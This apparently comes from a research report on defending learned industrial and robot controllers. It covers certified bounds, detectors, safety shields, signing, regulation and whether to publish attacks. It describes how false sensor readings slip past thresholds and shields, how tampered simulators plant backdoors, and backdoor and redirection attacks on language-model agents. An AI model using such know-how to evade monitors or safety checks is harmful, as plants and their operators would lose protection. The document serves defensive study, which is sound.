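Here Wᵢ is the table of weights in layer i, and ‖Wᵢ‖ is the largest factor by which that layer can magnify a change. If each of three layers can at most double a change, L is no more than 8, and a sensor error of 0.05 can change the action by no more than 0.4. A designer can penalise the product of the ‖Wᵢ‖ while training a controller. Shi and colleagues used the same penalty on their attacker so that its disturbances would vary smoothly, as real ones do.

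Limiting how steeply the action can change with the observation gives a guarantee for every possible observation, which adversarial training does not. However, the limit causes problems when the task calls for a sudden response. Suppose a car should go from no braking to full braking as the distance to an obstacle falls from 21 to 20 metres. Limiting the slope to a tenth of what this requires would spread the change over ten metres, and the car would brake either too early or too late.

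A less strict version penalises differences in the action only around observations that occur in training. Elsewhere, the policy can still respond sharply to small changes in the observation, but the method gives no guarantee there. Chung and Zhang describe an earlier controller for solar equipment that used this approach.

Restricting the available actions, as the house-battery experiment did with fixed charging levels, also limits the harm from small errors, but it makes control coarser.

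### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a proof that no false observation within the limit ε can push the action outside a stated range. The simplest method replaces each reading with an interval and carries the interval through the network's arithmetic. Take a tiny policy with one reading x and one action u:

u = max(0, 2x) − max(0, x − 1)

If the reported value is 1 and may be wrong by 0.1, the true x lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The first term then lies between 1.8 and 2.2, and the second between 0 and 0.1. Subtracting the extremes proves that u lies between 1.7 and 2.2, but its actual range is 1.8 to 2.1. The proven range is correct but wider than necessary, because the calculation pairs the highest value of the first term with the lowest value of the second, and no single x produces both. In a large network, this excess grows from layer to layer, until the certified range may cover every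 action the equipment can take.

Limiting one action does not limit what happens over a whole run. Let dₜ be the distance between the machine's state under attack and the state it would otherwise have reached. Suppose that a fraction q of any deviation survives to the next step, and that a false reading adds at most c:

dₜ₊₁ ≤ q·dₜ + c

With q = 0.9 and c = 0.2, the deviation never exceeds c/(1 − q) = 2, however long the attack lasts. If q rises to 1.1, the machine amplifies its own deviations, and the bound exceeds 230 after 50 steps. Certificates should therefore work better for a slow process that settles by itself than for a robot that must keep balancing.

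The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the machine and on the attacker staying within ε. Designers can train a policy to have tighter bounds, but this tends to make it more cautious. Most work of this kind has used small networks and simulated tasks, so it offers little evidence about industrial controllers.

### Detecting false readings

A detector compares each reading with a prediction and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold τ:

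|reading − prediction| > τ

The prediction may come from earlier readings, a model of the equipment, or other sensors. For example, the electricity flowing into a junction must equal the electricity flowing out, so an attacker who controls only one meter will struggle to keep all the readings consistent. Chung and Zhang cite a detector for networks with a lot of solar power that checks whether voltage readings are consistent across locations and over time.

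An attacker who knows a detector's threshold can stay below it. Suppose a detector predicts a tank's level from the previous reading and the known inflow, and sounds an alarm when the reading differs from the prediction by more than 2. If the attacker lowers the reported level by 1 more at each step, every difference is 1 and no alarm sounds, but after six steps the reading is 6 too low. A detector that adds up the differences would catch this, but its threshold has to allow for the drift of ordinary sensors.

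A lower detection threshold catches more attacks and produces more false alarms. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means about three false alarms a day. The plant also needs a safe response to each alarm. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* proposes correcting the suspicious observation, which lets the policy keep working but can remove the signs of a real emergency.

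Another response is to hand control to a backup policy. Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, trained a detector to recognise states from which the main policy would fail, and a second policy to bring the machine back to safety. They tested this on 20 simulated controllers, including walking robots, lines of cars and an F-16 fighter aircraft. It succeeded in 82.6 to 100 per cent of cases, and they report no noticeable loss of performance. The defence doesn't need access to the main policy's parameters, so it suits plants that buy their controllers from a supplier.

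In these tests, the attacker moved the machine itself into a dangerous state, and the detector received accurate information about that state. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well the detector handles falsified readings. An attacker who can make a dangerous state look safe to the policy may also be able to make it look safe to the detector.

### Shields

A shield is a separate check that blocks or replaces unsafe actions before they reach the equipment. It does not depend on why the policy chose an unsafe action, so it can help against false readings, backdoors and ordinary mistakes.

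In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (April 2026), Malik built a safety shield for simulated grids. Before each action, the shield simulates the grid one step ahead. If the action would overload a line, the shield blocks it and the controller does nothing. Malik also tried a two-level design, in which the policy proposes a general move from a short list and a lower layer checks and executes it.

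The main test used a 14-bus grid that lost a line at the start of each run. A loading of 1 means a line carries as much as it safely can.

| Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Average peak loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the survival time, and adding the two-level design produced the remaining gain. The shielded policy reached an average peak loading of 1.14, although Malik describes safety here as a hard constraint that holds regardless of the policy. A shield can only select from the available actions, and after a line fails, every one of them may leave another line overloaded.

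The shield had no visible downside in normal operation on this grid. Average survival rose from 164 to 188 steps, and the reward rose too. But on a larger grid, it brought almost no benefit. Every version survived all 200 steps, and the full design blocked about 12 actions per run to reduce peak loading from 0.88 with the policy alone to 0.87.

These figures need confirmation. The paper still contains a drafting note about replacing its figures, and it gives the larger grid 118 buses in one place and 59 lines in another, too few to connect that many buses. Malik also tested only equipment failures, with no attacker and with accurate measurements throughout.

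A shield needs accurate measurements because it predicts the effect of an action from the measured state. For example, suppose a tank overflows at 100. The true level is 96, but an attacker has made the sensor report 90. The policy's next action would add 8. Working as designed, the shield calculates 90 + 8 = 98 and allows the action, but the true level rises to 96 + 8 = 104 and the tank overflows.

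A shield with its own independent sensor would have calculated 96 + 8 = 104 and blocked the action. The attacker would then have to falsify both sensors, which is much harder if the sensors use different wiring and computers. The plant has to buy and maintain the extra sensor, and accept occasional shutdowns when an error makes the two readings differ. The Triton attack showed that separate equipment needs protection too.

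A plant with only one sensor can add a safety margin instead. To tolerate errors of up to ε, the shield must refuse any action for which

reported level + requested amount + ε > 100

With ε = 6, the shield refuses the request in the example, because 90 + 8 + 6 = 104, which is over the limit of 100. But when the sensor is accurate, the plant can never fill the tank above 94, so it loses the use of 6 per cent of the tank's capacity every day, even if no attack ever comes. A sensor error of 10 would still defeat the shield.

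Looking only one step ahead is another limitation. A tank stops filling soon after its valve closes, but a heavy vehicle keeps moving after it brakes, so by the time the next step looks dangerous, it may be too late to prevent a collision. Looking further ahead helps, but it takes more computing and the predictions are less reliable.

### Checking where simulators and models come from

A digital signature can help stop a developer from installing a tampered component, which none of the defences that watch a running controller would do. The publisher uses a secret key to calculate a code from a file's contents, and anyone can check the code with the matching public key. Changing even one character of the file makes the check fail.

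Raff and colleagues recommend signing each item of training data together with its label, so that developers can detect later tampering and return to an earlier, clean version. RL developers could also sign simulator releases, training records and finished policies. Signing takes staff time and careful handling of the keys, but doesn't affect the controller's performance.

A signature proves who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file was safe when it was signed. The backdoor registered as CVE-2024-3094 came from someone who had earned the authority to publish the software's releases, so a valid signature would not have exposed it. Signing training records has a similar weakness, because an attacker with malware in the training computer's memory, which SleeperNets requires, might alter a record before the program signs it or steal the signing key.

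Researchers have also broken some defences against backdoors in the policy. In 2022 Bharti and colleagues proposed cleaning each observation before the policy receives it. Normal observations vary in only a limited number of ways, so the method learns these from clean runs and removes everything else, including an unfamiliar trigger. In 2024 Vyas and two colleagues showed in the Atari game Breakout that this kind of cleaning works poorly when the trigger resembles normal game content. They had more success looking for unusual activity inside the neural network, but an attacker who knew about that check could try to train a policy that avoids it.

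Extra training on clean data is not a reliable cure either, since it weakened the backdoor of Liu and colleagues only slightly.

The remaining measures do not depend on recognising the trigger. They are the code inspection and weights-only downloads already described, and a shield between the policy and the equipment. The shield's designers still have to define what counts as unsafe, and limits on speed and force alone would not have stopped the robot arms from dropping their parts.

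### Managing the risk without a robust model

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should not try to make their models robust at all, because changes to the surrounding system can reduce the risk more cheaply. They support this with a simple calculation. Let A be the share of decisions that an ordinary model gets right, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust one makes mistakes on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If all mistakes cost the same, and training costs are left out, the robust model is worth having only if

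z < A × p

Suppose a model is 95 per cent accurate and faces attacks in 1 per cent of cases. Replacing it with a robust model would do more harm than good if the robust model's accuracy were below 94.05 per cent, a loss of more than 0.95 percentage points.

Raff and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes rarely all cost the same. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same equation gives

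z < kpA / (1 − p + kp)

If k is 100 and the other numbers stay the same, the limit rises from 0.95 to about 48 percentage points, and almost any robust model becomes worthwhile. If attacks are also a hundred times rarer, the limit falls back to about 0.94. So the answer depends mostly on k multiplied by p. For an industrial plant, k may be enormous and p tiny, and nobody has the data to estimate their product. The calculation also treats each decision as either right or wrong, which does not fit a controller whose small errors accumulate.

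Raff and colleagues suggest restricting who can send inputs to a model, adding hand-written rules, checking a random sample of its decisions and retraining it regularly so that attacks prepared in advance stop working. They cite research in which attacks succeeded at most 33 per cent of the time when the attacker had imperfect knowledge of the model, compared with 100 per cent when the attacker knew everything. For the fraud against a tax authority's facial recognition system, they recommend in-person registration and a cryptographic key rather than a better face model.

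The equivalent measures in a chemical plant are limits on commands, independent interlocks and a manual fallback, much like those at Yokkaichi. Regular retraining suits a plant less well, because each new policy would need checking before it could control the valves. Mobile robots have fewer options. An emergency stop does not keep a legged robot upright, so the policy itself has to cope with disturbances.

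Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models for governments and their suppliers, banks, companies whose models many others use, and high-value targets. A national grid operator plausibly belongs on that list. They expect attacks on models to become the easiest route for attackers once ordinary security improves. They advise these organisations to list their models and the plausible attacks on each, then make the riskiest models robust. Few companies seem ready to do this. Only six of the 28 in a survey that Raff and colleagues cite were prepared to assign staff to the work.

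### What governments ask of operators

Governments have begun to ask operators for similar measures. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all. Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor and run industrial equipment. The risks it lists include models that gradually stop matching the process they describe and AI systems that bypass safety procedures.

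Cyber Compliance Watch summarises the guidance in four principles. Operators should understand the risks of AI in industrial equipment, consider carefully where to use it and how to protect its data, set up governance with continuous testing and security audits, and keep human oversight and plans for handling incidents. The guidance is voluntary, so its effect depends on whether operators follow it.

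By contrast, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act legally requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their working life. Suppliers can achieve robustness through backup plans and technical redundancy. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against tampered training data or pre-trained components, and against inputs designed to make a model fail. These categories cover most of the attacks researchers have demonstrated on learned controllers.

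The duties do not yet apply, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act to postpone them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules for listed high-risk uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* places critical infrastructure under the December 2027 date.

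For critical infrastructure, the Act treats AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component, so a power station controller that only saves steam may fall outside that category. Most of the duties fall on the supplier, although an operator that builds its own system can count as a supplier.

Robots follow a different regulatory route. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that the main technical requirements for AI with a safety function in a machine will move into the EU's machinery law. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the change was made because applying the AI Act and the machinery law together could have created overlaps.

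Technical standards are supposed to turn these broad duties into specific tests, and a supplier that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. So a supplier preparing for 2027 has no official EU standard for how strong an attack its controller must withstand.

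New York regulators are still finding out how utilities use AI. The state began an audit of gas, water and electricity companies on 17 September 2026 (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The order gave them 60 days, until 16 November, to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for managing it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The regulators will compare those policies with accepted governance frameworks. Utilities will also have to report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026).

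The uses mentioned so far are mostly forecasting, inspection and customer service, not direct control of equipment. But the order defines AI broadly enough to include any system that makes decisions affecting the physical world, so utilities would have to list any learned controller they use. If they describe their systems in enough detail, the inventories could provide one of the first official counts of learned controllers run by a region's utilities.

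## What are the arguments for publishing an attack and for withholding it?

Shi and colleagues built an attacker that made their walking robot fall, which let them retrain the robot to stay upright. Their paper lets other robot makers run the same test, but it could also help someone who wants to topple a robot. Anyone who discovers an attack on a learned controller therefore has to decide whether to publish it, and in how much detail.

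### The reasons researchers give

Liu and colleagues, who planted a backdoor through a tampered training partner, defend publication most forcefully. They assume that motivated attackers will develop new attacks and hide them from defenders, so the security gained by ignoring attacks is "illusory". They also appeal to a "clear consensus" among computer security researchers that responsible disclosure makes systems safer. But responsible disclosure in that field usually means warning whoever can fix a flaw before telling the public. Their attack exploits the common practice of training with downloaded partners, not one company's product, so there is no obvious party to warn.

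Rathbun and colleagues concede that a capable adversary could use their tampered-simulator method in a real attack, and they write that no existing defence directly applies to it. They still released their code and a full list of settings so that others could replicate the work and build on it. An earlier backdoor paper by Rathbun and others, *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024), makes the same concession and advises developers to isolate their training systems.

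*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on false camera images, presents its results as evidence that better defences are urgently needed. The code was published with the paper.

Research on other kinds of AI offers further reasons to publish. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack on language models that requires two separate kinds of access, both hard to get. Its ethics statement argues that the attack is hard to use but much easier to block once people know about it, and that similar attacks are already well documented. *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026), which describes an attack on AI agents that operate a computer for their user, argues that new attacks have consistently led to research on defences.

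| Reason for publishing | Who gives it | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers will find the method anyway | Liu and colleagues | Attackers have the skill, time and interest |
| Attacks stimulate work on defences | Rathbun and colleagues; *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* | Someone builds a defence and operators install it |
| The attack is hard to use and easy to block | *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* | The people who could block it hear about it and act |
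| Similar attacks are already public | *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* | The new paper adds little for an attacker |
| Others should be able to replicate the work | Rathbun and colleagues | Replication needs the full code |

None of these ethics and impact statements estimates how many more people could carry out the attack after publication, or how many systems would become safer. Without such estimates, a reader can't tell whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

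### Would attackers find it anyway?

If attackers would soon develop a method themselves, publishing it gives them little and gives defenders a warning. But the skill and time an attack requires are real barriers. Specialists took about seven years to get from *TrojDRL*, which altered a policy's rewards, to attacks that do not alter the rewards. An attacker who wanted such a method in 2020 would have had to do that research first.

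Two separate teams, at the University of Melbourne and Northeastern University, published attacks of this kind in the same year. This suggests that several groups can take the next step once a field has reached a certain point. The argument that others would discover an attack anyway is therefore stronger for a small improvement on known work than for a new idea.

Software flaws give a rough idea of how long withholding an attack keeps it secret. *SoK*, a review of AI's effect on the search for software flaws (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7 per cent of privately held zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) each year. If that rate stayed constant, only about a quarter would be rediscovered within five years, so withholding them would keep most of them secret for at least that long.

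AI may be changing this debate. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language used for websites, within six weeks, and attackers began trying to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. The maintainers of Linux now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

What the most capable attackers can do is also a poor guide to what others can do. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that a state agency may be able to repeat a piece of research unaided while many other wrongdoers can't. They also reject the excuse that another team would soon publish the same result. If every team reasoned that way, every team would publish, so Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to follow.

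### Do defenders need the attack itself?

Good evidence supports giving defenders strong attacks. In the voltage-control study, a controller withstood a simple attack but broke its voltage limits under a stronger one, so anyone who had only the simple attack would have judged it safe.

Software repair has a similar problem. The usual test of a patch is to rerun the original attack. According to *PatchBench* (2026), this test overstates the number of correct AI-written patches by a factor of 1.83, so only about 55 of every 100 patches that pass are correct. A published attack gives defenders a test, but they need to vary the attack before they trust the result.

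A better test does not help much if the flaw has no fix. Rathbun and colleagues note that attackers using evasive triggers have easily broken some defences meant to work against every backdoor. Those defences also need clean training data for comparison, and the user of a tampered simulator has none. Publishing attacks may well lead to research on defences, but a new defence does not protect a plant until somebody installs it.

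Shevlane and Dafoe describe a case from 2003 in which a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one. By his own account, no simple and completely effective countermeasure existed short of giving up master keys. Owners would have had to replace the locks in each building by hand. The researcher came from computer security, where publication was normal, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

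General attack methods also keep working after a single flaw is fixed. A published attack on one software flaw loses value as people install the patch, but the tampered-simulator method relies on random actions working badly in almost every task, which no update will change. Retraining removed a weakness in ANYmal's policy, but attackers could use the same search against the next one. Testers can keep using such methods too, so whether a lasting method is worse to publish than a short-lived one depends on whether defenders keep testing.

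### Would a warning without the recipe be enough?

One argument for publishing an attack is that buyers and regulators need a working demonstration. Plant managers are unlikely to pay for a second sensor if they hear only that a neural network could in theory be fooled. A video of one robot driving into another is more persuasive. A regulator writing a test also needs to know how large an error to include.

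People who need to be warned about an attack may not need the means to repeat it. A buyer could include the 3-degree orientation error that toppled the ANYmal robot in a contract's terms without seeing any code. Shevlane and Dafoe add that raising the alarm is redundant when defenders already know about the problem. European lawmakers evidently know about these attacks, because the AI Act already covers them. Attacks on machine learning have been published for years, yet few companies in a survey cited by Raff and colleagues were ready to assign staff to the problem.

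The strongest reply is that publishing a method lets outsiders check what access an attack really needs, and so whether the threat has been exaggerated. Fan and colleagues' attack on a driving policy and Huang and colleagues' backdoor both appear to need more access than the two teams stated, which readers can learn only from the published details of the methods. A reader who saw just the success rates would have overestimated both threats. Checking the required access can save operators from spending money on the wrong defence.

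### Does secrecy protect careless suppliers?

A supplier can easily ignore a flaw that its customers never hear about. Publication gives customers a reason to complain and competitors a selling point. Shevlane and Dafoe cite the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued that openness suits software because its flaws are hard to keep secret and public knowledge of them prompts programmers to fix them. An army, by contrast, gains nothing by publishing a map of its minefields, since outsiders have little to teach it about them.

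Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) argue in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* that the attacker is not always the wrongdoer. Protesters may use altered images to evade facial recognition, and an attack that extracts a credit-scoring model may be one of the few ways to learn whether the model discriminates by race or gender. Suppressing such attacks would protect the system's owner from the people the system is used to assess. This argument for publishing seldom applies to learned controllers, which mostly operate equipment rather than make decisions about people.

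Public pressure also works only on someone who can fix the weakness. If a supplier ships every controller with the same password, publishing that fact may shame it into changing its practice, without anyone having to publish an attack on the RL policy. When a weakness comes from RL itself, no supplier has been negligent and none can remove it alone. A supplier could still neglect known precautions, such as checking where its simulator came from, but a customer can ask about those without knowing how to tamper with a simulator.

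### Shevlane and Dafoe's account of the balance

People cited a consensus in computer security to defend publishing before there was research on backdoors in RL. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that writes text, because of concerns about misuse. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, criticised the delay, saying that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a model, he accepted that it carried dangers and argued that they made openness more important, as in security research. If danger and its absence both count in favour of publishing, the argument can't help anyone decide when to withhold something.

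In response to that debate, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more, which they call its offence-defence balance. They expect the answer to differ between fields.

How much publishing an attack helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. To apply it, they need to notice the paper, understand it, and have the other skills and resources that an attack requires. Publishing a defence can also help attackers, who can, for example, practise against a published detector until it stops raising alarms.

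Defenders, like attackers, may already have the knowledge or be unable to apply it. Publication helps defenders more if it leads more people to look for a solution, if a solution exists, and if that solution can spread easily. A company can repair its website for every visitor at once, but a solution that requires thousands of separate owners to act spreads far more slowly. The more harm an attack could do, the more it matters whether publication helps attackers or defenders more.

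Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the research but not to do it themselves, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The zone is wider when a discovery takes rare talent, because hardly anyone could have made it independently, and when the paper comes with tools that beginners can use.

These criteria favour publishing software flaws, since makers can often patch them within weeks and send the patch to users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that misuse of AI often exploits people's habits, which cannot be patched. For example, criminals have imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, and people will continue to recognise one another by voice.

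This reason carries over only partly to learned controllers, which are easier to repair in some ways and harder in others:

- **A fleet of walking robots.** A maker could send a retrained policy to every robot at once. Among the attacks on physical machines, this is the best case for publishing.
- **A plant that needs a second sensor.** Engineers would have to visit each site, buy the part and perhaps wait for a maintenance shutdown. The attack could spread much faster than the repair.
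- **Developers who download simulators.** They can switch to one whose code they have read, but each of them has to do so separately, and code inspection can miss things.

The framework leaves out the other benefits of open science, as Shevlane and Dafoe acknowledge, so a paper that slightly reduces security could still be worth publishing. It also lists factors without weighting them, so two people who accept all of them can disagree about a particular paper.

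### How many sites would have to make the repair?

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on repair. Suppose ten groups can carry out an attack before a paper appears and 40 can afterwards. Let f be the share of vulnerable sites that make a repair because of the paper. If exposure is the number of capable groups multiplied by the share of sites still vulnerable, it is 10 × 1 = 10 before publication and 40(1 − f) afterwards. Publication reduces exposure only if

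40(1 − f) < 10, which means f > 0.75

More than three-quarters of the sites must make the repair. In general, if the number of capable groups rises from N₀ to N₁, the repaired share must exceed 1 − N₀/N₁. If publication doubles the number of groups, repairs at just over half of the sites are enough, but if it multiplies the number by ten, more than 90 per cent of sites must make the repair. When there is no fix, the repaired share is zero, so any increase in capable groups makes matters worse.

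The model leaves out time. Including it strengthens the case for withholding if attackers learn faster than sites make repairs. Suppose the number of groups jumps to 40 immediately, while the repaired share rises steadily from zero to 90 per cent over a year. Exposure stays above its old level of 10 for the first ten months and falls to 4 by the end of the year, but it takes three years for total exposure since publication to drop to what it would have been without the paper. This assumes that the number of groups would otherwise have stayed at ten. If more groups would have discovered the attack anyway, it takes less time.

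The model also weights all sites equally. If the unrepaired quarter includes the largest power stations, repairing the rest achieves much less than the formula implies. Attackers may focus on the sites that remain vulnerable, and repairs may only partly work.

Being able to carry out an attack also doesn't mean wanting to. The intruders in Poland relied largely on weak passwords, and a paper on false sensor readings would probably have made no difference to them. If so, publication adds more people who could attack than people who would. Publication can also lead to defences that work against later attacks, and the model doesn't count this benefit.

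### What a paper adds for an attacker

A paper can disclose an attack at several levels of detail, and each one saves the attacker different work.

| What becomes public | What it saves the attacker | What the attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| That the attack is possible | Effort on ideas that lead nowhere | A method, a program, a target and access |
| The method | The research | A working program, a target and access |
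| The code | Most of the programming | A model or copy of the target, and access |
| A version fitted to one target | Nearly all the preparation | Access |

Shevlane and Dafoe expect the scientific insight to help highly skilled attackers most, because they can write the code themselves. Code matters more to less skilled attackers, and trained networks matter more to those who can't afford the computing needed to train their own. Withholding the code therefore does little to stop a well-funded state agency, but it may stop a student or a small criminal group.

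Knowing that an attack exists can be very useful, even without the details. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes an open-source maintainer whose AI agents found a software flaw before the public patch was available, when he knew only "roughly what it was about". The agents presumably had the program's source code to search. But someone who heard that a certain plant's controller had a weakness would need its policy, or a simulator good enough to train a substitute, before agents could search for the weakness.

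For most learned controllers, the hardest part of an attack is likely to be fitting it to the target. The attackers of ANYmal had a good simulator of the robot and could read its internal measurements. ENEOS and Yokogawa built their simulator from the plant's own data, which outsiders don't have. If a paper describes a method but no real installation, an attacker therefore still has much of the work to do. This is less true of a robot that anyone can buy, because an attacker can practise on a copy.

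### How far AI shortens the way from paper to program

AI agents can now do some of the programming needed to turn a description of an attack into working code. They are best at running code that already exists. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the top score on the hardest tasks of CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can rerun released research code, rose from 21 per cent in 2024 to 78 per cent with a model from late 2025. The benchmark's maintainers then declared it solved. Running working code that researchers have released now takes much less skill than it did two years ago.

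Agents are much worse at reproducing a paper's results when the code is missing. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 machine-learning papers from a 2025 conference, together with whatever each paper's authors had released. An agent succeeded if it ran the experiment itself and obtained the paper's main result within a set tolerance.

| What the paper's authors released | Share reproduced by the best agent |
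|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

These figures suggest that withholding code still makes reproduction harder, but they don't measure the effect precisely. Each row covers a different set of about 33 papers, and those without code may have been harder to reproduce for other reasons. The four models also did not include the strongest available. Salunkhe and colleagues mention an earlier effort in which people reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64 per cent) without using the original code. Other researchers attribute failures like the remaining 93 partly to missing code, so withholding it can hinder people as well as agents.

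Stronger models face similar difficulties outside machine learning. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a benchmark from UniPat AI, covers 93 experiments in fields from chemistry to robotics that must run in specialised scientific software. The best of ten combinations of model and software fully reproduced 14 per cent of the experiments, although the highest average score for partial progress was 59 per cent. Agents often built and ran a simulation but failed to show that it supported the paper's claim. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) found that agents had more difficulty with recent papers than with older ones, possibly because the models had seen less about them in training. The same difficulty would apply to a newly published attack.

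The benchmark *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to an attacker's own work. It tests whether agents can break defences against altered inputs, which specialists in attacks on machine learning do regularly. The paper's agent broke 75 per cent of the defences written as exercises but only 13 per cent of those from real research. A stronger language model broke 21 per cent of the real ones. Current models would probably do considerably better than these results from March 2025.

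Such benchmarks can understate or overstate how useful an agent would be to an attacker. They require the agent to match a published result, while an attacker needs only a program that works well enough, so a failed reproduction may still be a usable attack. However, they also make the task easier by defining it clearly and often supplying the right software, while a real attacker has to make the method work on somebody else's equipment.

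Tests on ordinary software show how hard that last step is. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tried three agents on 80 known web flaws. The agents could reproduce flaws in simple software libraries but consistently failed when a flaw involved several connected components and a login. *CyberBinGym* (2026) gave agents a program from before and after a security patch. The best agent triggered the underlying flaw in 88 per cent of tasks but turned it into a complete exploit in only 20 per cent. With standard defences switched off, the best agent in *ExploitGym* (2026) built working exploits for 157 known flaws, each within two hours. Switching the defences on reduced the success rate substantially, but not to zero.

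### Which side AI helps

In software, a fix can now reveal the attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working exploits for six releases, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A retrained control policy probably reveals less, because its changed weights don't point to a faulty line of code.

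Records of real attacks do not yet show attackers gaining an advantage over defenders. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 newly disclosed software vulnerabilities in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. For flaws that attackers exploited soon after disclosure, the median time until the US government listed them as exploited has stayed between two and five days every year since 2022. The time from report to fix had not clearly changed either. Lbath and colleagues caution that attackers may not yet use AI on a large scale, or may use it in ways that don't appear in the records.

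Software owners seem to have gained the most so far. Reports that vendors and projects issued about their own products rose 2.8 times, while third-party reports rose 1.6 times. Owners can also act on what they find. When outsiders sent maintainers findings in bulk, the maintainers fixed only 5 to 26 per cent of them, although differences in the reports' quality and severity may explain part of this.

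Defenders may also get better tools before attackers do. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the gap between the most capable closed models and those anyone can download as time for defenders with access to the closed models to prepare. Lbath and colleagues estimate the gap at about eight months on security benchmarks, while other evaluators found a shorter one. Withholding an attack's code may delay attackers for a similarly limited time, since each new generation of agents is likely to need less help from the researchers to reproduce the attack.

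A plant that waits for a yearly shutdown to install a sensor could miss an eight-month window, though that may be enough time to patch a browser. A company that owns both the policy and an accurate simulator, as ENEOS does, could have an AI agent test its controller against a published attack before most outsiders could build a substitute. A plant that bought its controller without the simulator would depend on its supplier to run that test.

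## What happened when vulnerabilities in software and industrial equipment were published?

Nobody has measured the effect of publishing an attack on a learned controller, because nobody is known to have used such an attack. The best substitute is evidence from software, where researchers have compared attacks before and after disclosure for more than twenty years. Industrial equipment offers only a few disputed cases, but they are relevant because its repairs are often slow and have to be made site by site, as many repairs to learned controllers would be.

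### From secrecy to coordinated disclosure

Until the early 1990s, people who found a security flaw usually told only the software's maker or CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC then warned the public in advisories that gave users enough detail to protect themselves. Many researchers believed makers used the secrecy to delay fixes. In 1993 some of them started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where people described flaws in detail, sometimes with working attack code and before any patch existed. This practice is called full disclosure.

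Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder of a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then tells the public after an agreed delay. CERT/CC set its delay at 45 days in 2000, and Google's Project Zero team chose 90 days in 2014.

Stewart and Cross (2013), in *Lessons learned*, describe two opposing predictions that data can test. Supporters of full disclosure expected it to make administrators and makers act faster, while supporters of coordinated disclosure warned that full disclosure could lead to more attacks.

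### Whether attacks rise after disclosure

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used 14 honeypots, which are internet-connected computers with no legitimate users, so almost all traffic to them is suspicious. They recorded traffic in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003, and searched it for known signs of attacks on 328 flaws chosen at random from a public database. In each period, a flaw was secret, public without a patch, or patched.

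On average, patched flaws attracted the most attacks. But when the researchers accounted for the time since publication and patching, the effect of a patch depended on whether the flaw was already public. Patching a public flaw reduced attacks, although they slowly rose again later, while patching a secret flaw caused a spike followed by a gradual decline. Attackers can learn about a flaw from its patch by comparing the old and new versions of the program to see what changed.

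Surprisingly, attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until the flaws were published and then fell rapidly, perhaps because users took precautions. This is weak support for full disclosure, though. The number of secret flaws in the sample dropped from 38 to 5 over the year, and every flaw studied eventually entered a public database, so the study could not cover flaws that stayed secret. Arora and colleagues also point out that honeypots can't detect attacks aimed at a particular organisation, which are the kind power station operators have most reason to fear.

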